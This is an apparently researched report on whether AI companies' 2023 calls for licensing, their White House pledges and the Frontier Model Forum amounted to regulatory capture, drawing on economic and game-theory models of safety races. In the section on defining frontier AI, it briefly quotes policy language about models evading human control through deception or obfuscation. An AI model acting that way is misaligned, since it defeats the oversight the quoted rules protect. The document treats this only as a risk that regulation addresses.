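If a licence cost $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, it would take up 0.5% of annual revenue at a company with $1 billion and 50% at one with $10 million. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes that compliance in general involves substantial fixed costs, which large companies can more easily afford. In July 2026, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were again backing regulation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly said that those companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get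 through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

An uneven burden isn't enough to make a licence profitable for the larger company, which has to pay too. It gains only if

*extra profit from weaker competition > its own cost of compliance.*

Suppose a $5 million licence fee closes ten small firms with revenues of $10 million each, and the leading company makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If it wins 10% of their $100 million in sales, it earns an extra $4 million and is $1 million worse off after paying the fee. If it wins 20%, it earns an extra $8 million and is $3 million better off. But a challenger with revenue of $500 million would pay 1% of it and stay in business, so the fee would remove the firms that threaten the leading company least.

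A one-off fee also works differently from the costs in Salop and Scheffman's example. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. A rival that has already paid $5 million for a licence has no new reason to raise its prices. So a fixed cost helps the leader mainly by making a rival close or discouraging a new one from starting.

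In a 2024 article for Econlib, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro accused Altman of seeking protection from competitors. They wrote that the capital required already made it difficult to enter the market, and that regulatory capture would make it virtually impossible. But the more that computing costs already keep newcomers out, the less an established company gains from a licence fee. If a company has to spend $50 million to train a frontier model, a $5 million licence adds only 10% to that cost.

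The agency's decisions could matter much more than its fees. A challenger that waits six months for permission may lose its chance to catch up, and one that is refused can't compete. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might approve frontier models, large and old producers can have an advantage even when nobody has captured the regulator. Frequent applicants tend to get quicker approval and need less evidence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published the same month as the White House signing, conceded that licensing developers could centralise power in the licensed companies.

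### Who accused the companies in 2023?

Within days of Altman's Senate testimony, the newsletter Hardcore Software called a request for regulation from a well-placed company an attempt at regulatory capture. It attributed the request to hubris, arguing that such a company believes it has a huge lead and that rules written with its help will raise the cost of entry and define the market on its terms. The newsletter added that the company also thinks it knows where the technology is going, and is usually wrong. For example, when AT&T settled its antitrust case in 1982, it gave up local telephone service to keep long-distance calls, and treated mobile phones as an afterthought.

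*Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape*, published in The Economist on 27 May 2023, accused the companies in its subheading of wanting to hold back open-source competitors. The columnist had visited Anthropic, where co-founder Jack Clark compared the need for international coordination on AI to a failed 1946 plan to put atomic weapons under United Nations control.

The best-known accuser was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In a June essay on the firm's website, he applied Yandle's categories to AI, arguing that the Baptists were naive and that the bootleggers usually won. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, Confino (2023) reported that he went further on a podcast. He said big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", in which nobody could work on AI without "fleets of lawyers",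 and that they were lobbying against open-source developers as well as startups. When Confino asked which companies he meant, a spokesperson declined to give examples.

In October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and had taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. In Business Insider's summary, he accused the companies of hoping to trigger strict rules. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he supported thoughtful regulation but thought requiring licences would "crush innovation".

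In a post quoted by Futurism, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He predicted that a small number of companies would control AI if they succeeded. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he also blamed a "superiority complex" among companies that thought only they could develop AI safely. If LeCun was right about that, some executives sincerely believed that their rivals were dangerous, rather than inventing a danger to keep them out.

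Hassabis denied the charge two days after LeCun's post. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* reports that his reasons for regulation were present harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He wanted the discussion to start well before the dangers arrived. These reasons explain why he might want rules, but they don't address LeCun's prediction about who would control AI under them.

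Of the three companies, LeCun's charge fits OpenAI best, because it had asked for licences. Google had opposed a new agency, and Amodei had asked for mandatory tests instead of licences, though a test that blocks release could also stop a competitor. None of the accusers produced an internal document or a witness showing that a company wanted licences to weaken its rivals; they inferred the motive from who would gain.

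### The leaked Google memo

At least one engineer at a leading company was worried about open-source competitors. In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, posted a memo on an internal system arguing that Google and OpenAI had been watching each other while open-source developers were "quietly eating our lunch". Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May, 12 days before Altman testified, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A "moat" is an advantage that protects a business from competitors.

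He traced the change to early March, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. A technique called low-rank adaptation had made fine-tuning much cheaper by storing the changes in a small set of extra numbers instead of altering every weight.

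Sernau wrote that within the next six weeks, university researchers fine-tuned LLaMA for about $300 to make Vicuna, which they considered close to Google's Bard, though he called their method of evaluation suspect. He also cited a test of another such model, Koala, in which users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. He concluded that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

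If many executives agreed with Sernau, they had a reason to want rules that would hold open-source developers back, but his memo does not mention regulation. He wanted Google to learn from outside developers, publish the weights of some small models and build a community around them, as it had with Android and Chrome. This was one engineer's view, and SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, disagreed with it. Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *'We have no secret sauce'*, reported that Google employees had shared it thousands of times, so it at least interested many of them. Google's spokesperson did not comment on the memo's content, but Pichai, the chief executive, had recently told investors that the company was well positioned in AI.

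The memo also does not match the licensing proposals well. Google, where Sernau worked, did not want a licensing agency. The models that worried him were small, with about 13 billion weights compared with 540 billion for Google's largest, so Altman's exemption for developers below a threshold would probably have covered them. Licensing could still have affected them indirectly, because many were modified versions of LLaMA and their makers depended on a large company publishing a good model to start from. If licensing had prevented Meta from publishing its next, more powerful model, hobbyists and startups could not have built on it, even if they needed no licence themselves. This effect would have been limited because, as Sernau noted, the chip company Cerebras had already trained open models from scratch.

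### Who would have crossed the threshold?

OpenAI responded to this charge by saying that small developers would be exempt and the burden would fall first on companies like itself. The exemption is a good reply to the claim that licensing would have crushed startups, as long as the threshold stayed near the frontier. But it would not have helped companies that were larger than startups and smaller than the market leader.

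*Certified Safe* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation used to train frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the leading companies would have reached a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest model of mid-2023 in about a year and a half, and a company two years behind them would have reached it two years later.

During those two years, only the leaders would have had to pay for licences and wait for approval. Licensing would have raised their own costs rather than their rivals', and the followers could have used the time to catch up. But it could have protected the leaders once the followers reached the threshold, because the followers would then have been dealing with an agency that the leaders already knew well, under tests that it had developed on the leaders' models.

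In the long run, the conditions attached to a licence might have mattered more than the threshold. The table compares how four conditions would have affected different developers above the threshold. OpenAI's proposals included the first two. Amodei agreed that there should be a way to recall unsafe models, and Microsoft wanted companies to know who their customers were.

| Condition | Leader that sells access | Well-funded challenger that sells access | Developer that publishes weights |
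|---|---|---|---|
| Pass safety tests | Already has a testing team | May have to build one | Must also consider how others could modify the model |
| Get permission before training | Possible delay | Possible delay while trying to catch up | Possible delay |
| Withdraw an unsafe model | Switches off access | Switches off access | Can't recall the copies |
| Know who the customers are | Checks its account holders | Checks its account holders | Can't identify everyone who has a copy |

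The last two conditions resemble the product standard that Salop and Scheffman described. OpenAI could have met them at little expense, but a company such as Meta, which published its weights, might have had to change its whole approach. Nobody can take back published weights, which is why the conditions would have burdened open-weight developers, and also why someone afraid of AI-assisted biological attacks would want them. The heavier burden on open-weight rivals therefore doesn't show why anyone proposed the conditions.

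Competition near the frontier turned out to be intense. R Street, a free-market think tank, cites research that the technological lead has alternated between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. It also reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street thinks this competition gives established firms a strong reason to seek protection from the state. On that reasoning, companies in 2023 would have had more to gain from delaying one another than from burdening startups. But a licence that applied equally to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have given none of them much advantage over the other two.

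Altman did not ask for a low threshold or a fixed number of licences, either of which would have kept out more competitors. Microsoft's request for licensed data centres had a clearer commercial benefit, because the company already rented out data centres, and many operators of critical infrastructure would probably have found it cheaper to rent from a large cloud company than to license their own facility.

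### Effects on competition in other industries

In other industries, regulation has burdened small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large, established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to make banks safer after the financial crisis, imposed high costs that led many smaller banks to leave the market.

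Andreessen also cited Dodd-Frank, but he claimed that the big banks had co-opted it. Peltzman's examples support a weaker conclusion, that a rule can reduce competition even if it does more good than harm. Small banks could have closed because of Dodd-Frank whether or not large banks wanted it.

The GDPR, which Pichai held up as a template for regulating AI, shows how penalties can also burden companies unevenly. The maximum fine that OpenAI risked in Italy could have taken most of its revenue for a year, while Google would have risked only 4% of its annual revenue.

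These comparisons apply only partly to AI licensing. Even small drug companies need approval for every new drug, but OpenAI wanted to exempt developers below a threshold. The comparison is closer for a rival just above the threshold, which would have faced the same process as the leaders with less money and experience.

### Why the July pledges could not raise rivals' costs

The July 2023 commitments imposed no duties on companies that didn't sign, so startups and Meta's open-weight competitors abroad could ignore them. If the commitments affected competition at all, they put the signatories at a slight disadvantage, because only the signatories had promised to pay for outside testers and write public reports. A desire to raise rivals' costs can therefore help explain why some companies asked for licences, but it is a poor explanation of why seven companies signed the commitments.

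The pledges could have burdened rivals indirectly if Congress had later turned them into law, because every developer would then have had to meet standards that the signatories already met. But most of the model-specific commitments covered only models more powerful than the frontier at the time, so a law that copied them would also have exempted most startups. If the companies made the pledges to gain this advantage, they were relying on Congress both to pass a law and to give it a broader scope.

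### Who gains from an accusation of capture?

Many of the accusers had business interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which was competing with OpenAI by publishing its models. Andreessen invested in startups and sat on Meta's board. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture because the accusations seemed to serve the accusers' interests. Their examples included statements by Andreessen and LeCun.

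Wei and colleagues also think the public debate defines regulatory capture too narrowly. Most people who accuse AI companies of it mean that established firms want strict rules to keep others out. But an industry can also capture policy by persuading a government to pass weak rules or none. In early 2024, most of the experts they interviewed did not think American AI policy reflected either kind of capture, though many worried about the industry's influence.

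In a later article, a16z repeated Andreessen's argument that campaigns for oversight often protected established companies, and gave this as a reason for its own political programme. Commercial interests don't make a16z's argument or OpenAI's safety concerns wrong, but Yandle's theory applies to opponents of regulation as well as supporters. A researcher who believes in open science and an investor who wants startups to avoid compliance costs can oppose the same licensing law, and the researcher's principles make the investor's case more persuasive.

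## Why did four companies found the Frontier Model Forum and define "frontier AI"?

Companies can influence regulation before anyone drafts a law by helping to decide which models it should cover and which dangers it should address. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published a definition of a frontier model when they founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The US federal government, the EU and California have since written rules for the most advanced models. Employees of three of the four companies helped develop the idea behind those rules, but there is little sign that lawmakers took it from the Forum, which has mainly helped its members exchange safety information.

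### The founding of the Forum

The companies announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it four aims:

- advance research on AI safety, including standardised tests of what models can do
- identify the best ways to develop and release frontier models responsibly
- share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies
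- support the use of AI on problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks.

The announcement fulfilled a promise the founders had made to the White House five days earlier to create or join a forum for shared safety standards. The fourth aim closely follows the last of the July 2023 commitments.

Five days is very little time for four competitors to agree on a new organisation, so they had probably planned it before they signed. They may have intended to found it anyway, in which case they promised only what they already planned to do. Or White House officials may have asked for a forum during the negotiations, and the companies then began work on it. The public record doesn't show which happened.

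The companies also had a practical reason to set up a formal body. Competitors that exchange information about their products risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids collusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could share and to set up legal protections. A company would want such protections whether it feared a catastrophe, hoped to keep rivals from cutting precautions, or only wanted to hear about security flaws early.

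### Which companies were at the frontier?

The founders defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can handle many different tasks. To join, a company had to develop and deploy such models, show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint projects.

Read literally, the definition excludes every existing model, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing model. GPT-4 would not have qualified on the day of the announcement, so OpenAI would not have met the Forum's membership requirement. The founders obviously didn't mean this, but an outsider couldn't tell from the wording which companies qualified, which left the decision to the founders.

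The Forum later broadened its definition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a frontier model is now, for membership purposes, one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best new model scores 80 on some test and the best year-old model scores 60, a company whose model scores 65 now counts as a frontier developer, even though it is well behind the leader. The Forum made this change to include more companies that could contribute.

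### Which harms count?

A law that covers only frontier models leaves out face-recognition systems and programs that rank job applicants, however much harm these do. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* lists other ways to decide what to regulate. A government could sort systems by risk, as the EU first proposed, or regulate them when companies start to sell them. It could also give different duties to each company in the supply chain, from the developer to the business that uses the model. Each of these approaches would have covered many companies that had nothing to do with frontier models.

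Singling out the most capable models also gives some harms priority over others. It makes sense only for harms that get worse as models become more capable, such as help with biological weapons. Biased hiring decisions are a poor fit, because old and simple programs can make them too.

*Brainrot* (2026), a critique of current priorities in AI policy, makes a related argument about addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities that they hand over to AI. It links the neglect of these harms to the power a few companies have over how the public and policymakers understand AI safety.

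The Forum's work fits this criticism fairly well. It concentrates on risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. A technical report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) adds models that act autonomously, for example by doing AI research. In July 2023 the same companies had also promised to test for bias and to study discrimination and privacy, but the Forum has given these much lower priority. One defence is that older bodies such as the Partnership on AI already worked on social harms, and the founders said they would support those bodies.

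### A definition based on danger

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 white paper by 24 authors on licensing and other rules, defined frontier models differently, as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples included escaping human control and letting a non-expert make a new biological weapon. A harmless model that outperformed everything on the market would meet the Forum's definition but not the paper's.

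The authors acknowledged that, under their definition, a regulator would have to judge whether a model might be dangerous before knowing whether the rules applied. Some therefore preferred a definition closer to the Forum's, which would cover any attempt to push general capabilities beyond those of existing models.

The paper suggested a compute threshold as a simple substitute for either definition, and gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The authors thought this was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model, and put the cost at close to $100 million or more. The amount of compute is known before training starts and is hard to dispute, and a company that can afford that much can probably afford to comply. The authors wanted a clear exemption below the threshold to protect small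 and academic developers.

The paper also described two ways the threshold could fail. First, more efficient methods would make a fixed number out of date, a problem Altman had raised in the Senate, and the paper suggested lowering the threshold over time. Second, a developer could publish the weights of a model below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until it passed the threshold. The paper therefore suggested that minimal rules on publishing weights might apply to models with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold's compute. Those rules would have covered open-weight developers that were well behind the leaders and exempt under the main threshold.

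### From the paper to the law

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the paper's number, requiring companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training, their security measures and their red-teaming results. The EU's AI Act, whose final terms negotiators agreed that December, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test it and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's both use 10²⁶, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

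| Definition | Which models are covered |
|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | General-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety |
| The Forum at its founding, July 2023 | Models that exceed the most advanced existing ones |
| The Forum today | Models that beat all others in wide use for at least 12 months |
| US executive order, October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations, as an interim reporting line |
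| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, for the strictest duties on general-purpose models |
| California, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) that a training run that crossed the American threshold would cost about $100 million, and one that crossed the European threshold about $10 million. He thought that very few American companies had spent the larger sum, while many companies had spent the smaller one, probably including the French developer Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

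Like Altman's proposed licences, a threshold at 10²⁶ would probably have imposed no duties on any model the leading companies were already selling.

### Did the companies supply the definition?

Seven of the white paper's authors, including three of the six lead authors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and an eighth had worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. The paper thanks Clark for feedback, along with Chris Meserole, who now runs the Forum. But it also states that the authors' organisations do not necessarily endorse it. Most of the authors worked elsewhere, among them Tim Fist of CNAS, who criticised the July 2023 commitments for exempting too many models. The paper also argues that self-regulation would probably not be enough, which would not help a company trying to avoid a law.

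There is good evidence that the paper, or a source close to it, influenced the executive order. The two texts share both the number and some unusual wording. The paper's examples of danger include "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order's definition of a dangerous model includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written such similar phrases independently. Still, the paper was public, so officials could have borrowed from it without speaking to a company. No published record shows who proposed the number or the phrase.

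Britain came closest to adopting the Forum's wording. For its AI safety summit in November 2023, the government defined frontier models as those that can "perform a wide variety of tasks" and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The first phrase also appears in the Forum's definition. The second differs mainly by adding "match", which fixes the logical flaw in the Forum's version. But the British definition only described the summit's subject and imposed no duties.

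The evidence that companies influenced European law is mixed. Microsoft had asked for rules that covered only the most capable models. The final law does place the strictest duties on those models, but it also places lighter duties on less capable general-purpose models. Google, another of the Forum's founders, had asked negotiators to reject a separate tier for the most capable models. This disagreement suggests that the four companies did not found the Forum to promote a single legal definition.

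Some AI companies supported compute thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists AI labs and scholars among the supporters, and Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that compute would be the easiest line to draw. This doesn't show that governments adopted the thresholds because companies supported them.

### What 17 experts thought of industry influence

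Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, though many also described other channels.

| Channel | Interviews | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering what lawmakers discuss, and setting default standards and measurements |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and similar work by companies and their trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence over researchers, for example through funding |
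| Information management | 9 | Control over what officials learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials adopting the views of people they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence over news coverage |

Defining "frontier AI" is a plausible example of agenda-setting, because a definition directs attention towards some problems and away from others. Someone looking for academic capture might also point to the white paper, which company employees wrote with university researchers. But the experts were describing the industry as a whole, and these counts don't measure the influence of the Forum or the paper.

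The sample is also small. If the researchers had drawn the 17 at random from all AI policy experts, a result of 15 would be compatible with a true share from about 64% to 99%. They didn't, so even that range may be too narrow. The count shows only how many experts brought up a channel, so someone who didn't mention media capture might still have agreed that it happens. It also doesn't show how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The sample had no current employees of the developers, who could have said what the companies were trying to do.

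Birhane and colleagues (2026) describe the companies' influence in much stronger terms. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they argue that AI companies and governments are joining forces and that policymakers should treat the result as an emergency.

### Lobby or source of expertise?

On the day the Forum launched, Fortune called it possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wrote that the companies had formed it to help craft new regulations. He interviewed Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer and author of a book on lobbying, who counted any attempt by an organisation to influence policy as lobbying and assumed that nobody who visits a policymaker's office is an altruist.

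The founders said the Forum would draw on its members' technical and operational expertise. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, thought it vital for companies, especially those working on the most powerful models, to agree on safety practices. Her point was reasonable in 2023, when only a few companies had trained such models and most of what they had learned about the models' failures was private.

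Fagan accepted much of this. He said that someone who knows how a company built a system and what data it used will always understand it better than an outsider, and that regulators "will always be behind". He expected lawmakers to use the Forum's knowledge cautiously and thought they were responsible for preventing undue influence.

Governments' lack of expertise is a reason both to consult developers and to distrust their advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave the same warning about its own proposals, and recommended that governments get detailed advice from academics and civil society before acting on them. Wei and colleagues suggested that governments develop more technical expertise of their own,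 which would make them less dependent on groups such as the Forum.

### What the Forum has done since 2023

By June 2026, Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders, and all six members were American. The current criteria, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, are stricter than the original ones in several ways. A company must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish its guidelines for managing those risks, and contribute money for at least three years. It must also have safety reviews that can lead it to delay or suspend a release, which the July 2023 commitments did not require. However, an operating board of members' representatives oversees the Forum, and members' fees fund it. The founders also planned an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but the Forum's current summary of its governance does not list one.

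In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on AI safety. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations since its founding. That amount is useful to academics, but it is only about a tenth of the white paper's estimate of the cost of a single training run at 10²⁶ FLOP.

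The technical reports have given members a common method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. In these frameworks, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets a level for each that calls for extra precautions, and says what it will do if a model reaches that level. In November 2026 the Forum also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad its effects are and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026).

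The information-sharing agreement is probably the Forum's most distinctive achievement. All the members signed it in March 2025, 20 months after the founding. It covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum planned to test sharing with companies outside it. Outsiders can't check how much the members share or what they hold back. But sharing flaws with competitors does little to influence lawmakers, so it is better evidence than anything the companies said at the launch that they wanted a working safety body.

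The Forum has a policy against lobbying, although American tax law would allow it to lobby because it is registered as a business association. The policy limits its members little, since each can employ its own lobbyists. The Forum still takes part in policy discussions, for example by filing public comments with government bodies. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections for companies that share information.

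Meserole's testimony shows how hard it is to separate expertise from advocacy. He told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, but he then advised Congress to build on existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law. He also argued that no effort to secure critical infrastructure would work without action against adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The copy, he said, gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Stopping this would also protect the members' businesses. By Fagan's broad definition this testimony was lobbying, though Congress had invited Meserole to speak and he openly represented the industry.

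The Forum has not become a regulator of its own industry. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing The Information, that three of the Forum's founders were planning a separate body to do more of that work. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The three companies based the plan on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. It was still unclear what the new body could do to a company that broke its rules.

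## Could the pledges stop rivals from racing each other on safety?

A developer that delays a model for extra safety tests may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. A company that wants to be careful therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful too, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described the problem this way. The July 2023 commitments were poorly suited to solving it because they had no outside checks or penalties.

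### When is a promise enough?

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to cut corners. In each cell of this made-up example, the first number is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The race between companies A and B is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful. A promise to be careful doesn't change this, because each company still does better by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 for breaking the promise would make both of them keep it, as long as somebody could tell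 who had broken it.

Now suppose that overtaking a careful rival is worth only 2, perhaps because careless developers have accidents that drive away customers.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts corners | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each developer prefers to be careful if the other is, and to cut corners if the other does. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability *p*, A does better by being careful when

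*3p > 2p + (1 − p)*, which means *p > ½*.

A public promise that raised *p* from 40% to 60% would be enough, even without any penalty, if A believed it. But a developer that plans to cut corners has a reason to make the same promise, because it gets 2 if its rival is careful and only 1 if not.

### Three models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

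In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s × e*. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε/n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s = μ / (e × n)*,

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

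In the model, more information makes the race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This is awkward for the July 2023 commitments, in which the companies promised to publish reports on what their AI systems could do. But such reports might also reassure rivals that a company was being careful. The model leaves out this benefit, as well as promises and penalties. Armstrong and colleagues only suggest that trust, joint projects or agreements might help teams avoid the race.

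Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used two-company tables like those above, with letters in place of numbers. They assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, and mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit, though they thought this unrealistic. They concluded that a company is more likely to be careful if:

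- it trusts its rivals to be careful
- everyone gains more when all are careful
- it loses less if it is careful and its rival isn't
- it gains less by exploiting a careful rival
- everyone does worse when nobody is careful.

Askell and colleagues argued that fines, lawsuits and lost customers all make cutting corners less profitable, and that this probably explains why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. They didn't calculate how large a penalty would have to be. Citing King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, they noted that successful self-regulation may require monitoring and meaningful sanctions. They were more hopeful about companies that deal with each other repeatedly. If a company can retaliate later against a rival that cheats, a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like an assurance game.

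Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled safety promises among AI developers. In the model, pairs of developers from a population of 100 race for a large prize, and developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. Precautions reduce careful developers' earnings at every step, while careless developers skip them and, in the main example, move 1.5 times as fast. A careless winner may lose everything in a disaster. At that speed, developers do better collectively by being careful if the chance of disaster is above 33%, but they settle on caution by themselves only if it is above 78%.

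Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers promise to be careful, but the promise took effect only if both made it. If one broke it, the other developer or an outside institution could slow the cheat down. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful developers kept their promise to anyone who had also promised, punished cheats, and cut corners against anyone who refused to promise. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers could get away with promising and then cheating. Weaker penalties from an institution also reduced careless behaviour less in the dilemma range.

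These results support voluntary promises only when someone can see and punish a violation. Han and colleagues also leave out harm to the public. In their model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's winnings but harms nobody else, so a race with a 30% chance of disaster counts as desirable innovation. If the model included deaths or damage outside the industry, caution would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

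### Did the companies think this way?

OpenAI was concerned about racing long before 2023, so the argument was not an excuse invented for the White House. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Three OpenAI employees wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, and they thanked Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, for his feedback.

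In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI again cited the charter's promise as a way to avoid racing late in AGI development. Three months later, its leaders suggested a yearly limit on the growth of capabilities, which would have served the same purpose.

Anthropic had a related hope, which it called a "race to the top". In September 2023, two months after the signing, it published its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had wanted other companies to introduce similar policies, which might then become industry standards or inform laws. It wrote this with hindsight, but in the same post it admitted that some of its other hopes for the policy had failed.

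These statements don't show which of the two games the companies thought they were in, because a company would want careful rivals in both, even though in a prisoner's dilemma it would still cut corners on safety once it had them. The companies' requests to governments are more informative. Amodei asked for compulsory tests, as we would expect from someone who doubted that promises would be enough. Microsoft tried to remove independent experts from the AI Act, which we would not expect from someone with that doubt. A wish to avoid a safety race is therefore a more plausible motive for Anthropic than for Microsoft.

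### Could the July 2023 commitments coordinate anyone?

Seven companies made the same promises on the same day, so none had to go first. This helps in an assurance game because each company could see that its main American rivals had accepted the same list of tests. The promise to share information about dangers could also have built trust over time. For precautions that cost little, such as a bounty programme, this may have been all the coordination the companies needed.

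The commitments did much less about speed, which is what developers gain by cutting corners in all three models. OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o are the kind of thing a safety race would produce, but even they may have complied with the commitments.

Rivals also couldn't easily tell who was keeping the commitments, and they couldn't count on anyone to punish a company that broke them.

Some important competitors never signed the pledges. The 16 eventual signatories included no Chinese developer, although Altman had told the Senate that he feared China might overtake American companies. France's Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, both founded in 2023, didn't sign either. Even if the signatories had trusted each other completely, each could still have worried about losing to a company that hadn't signed.

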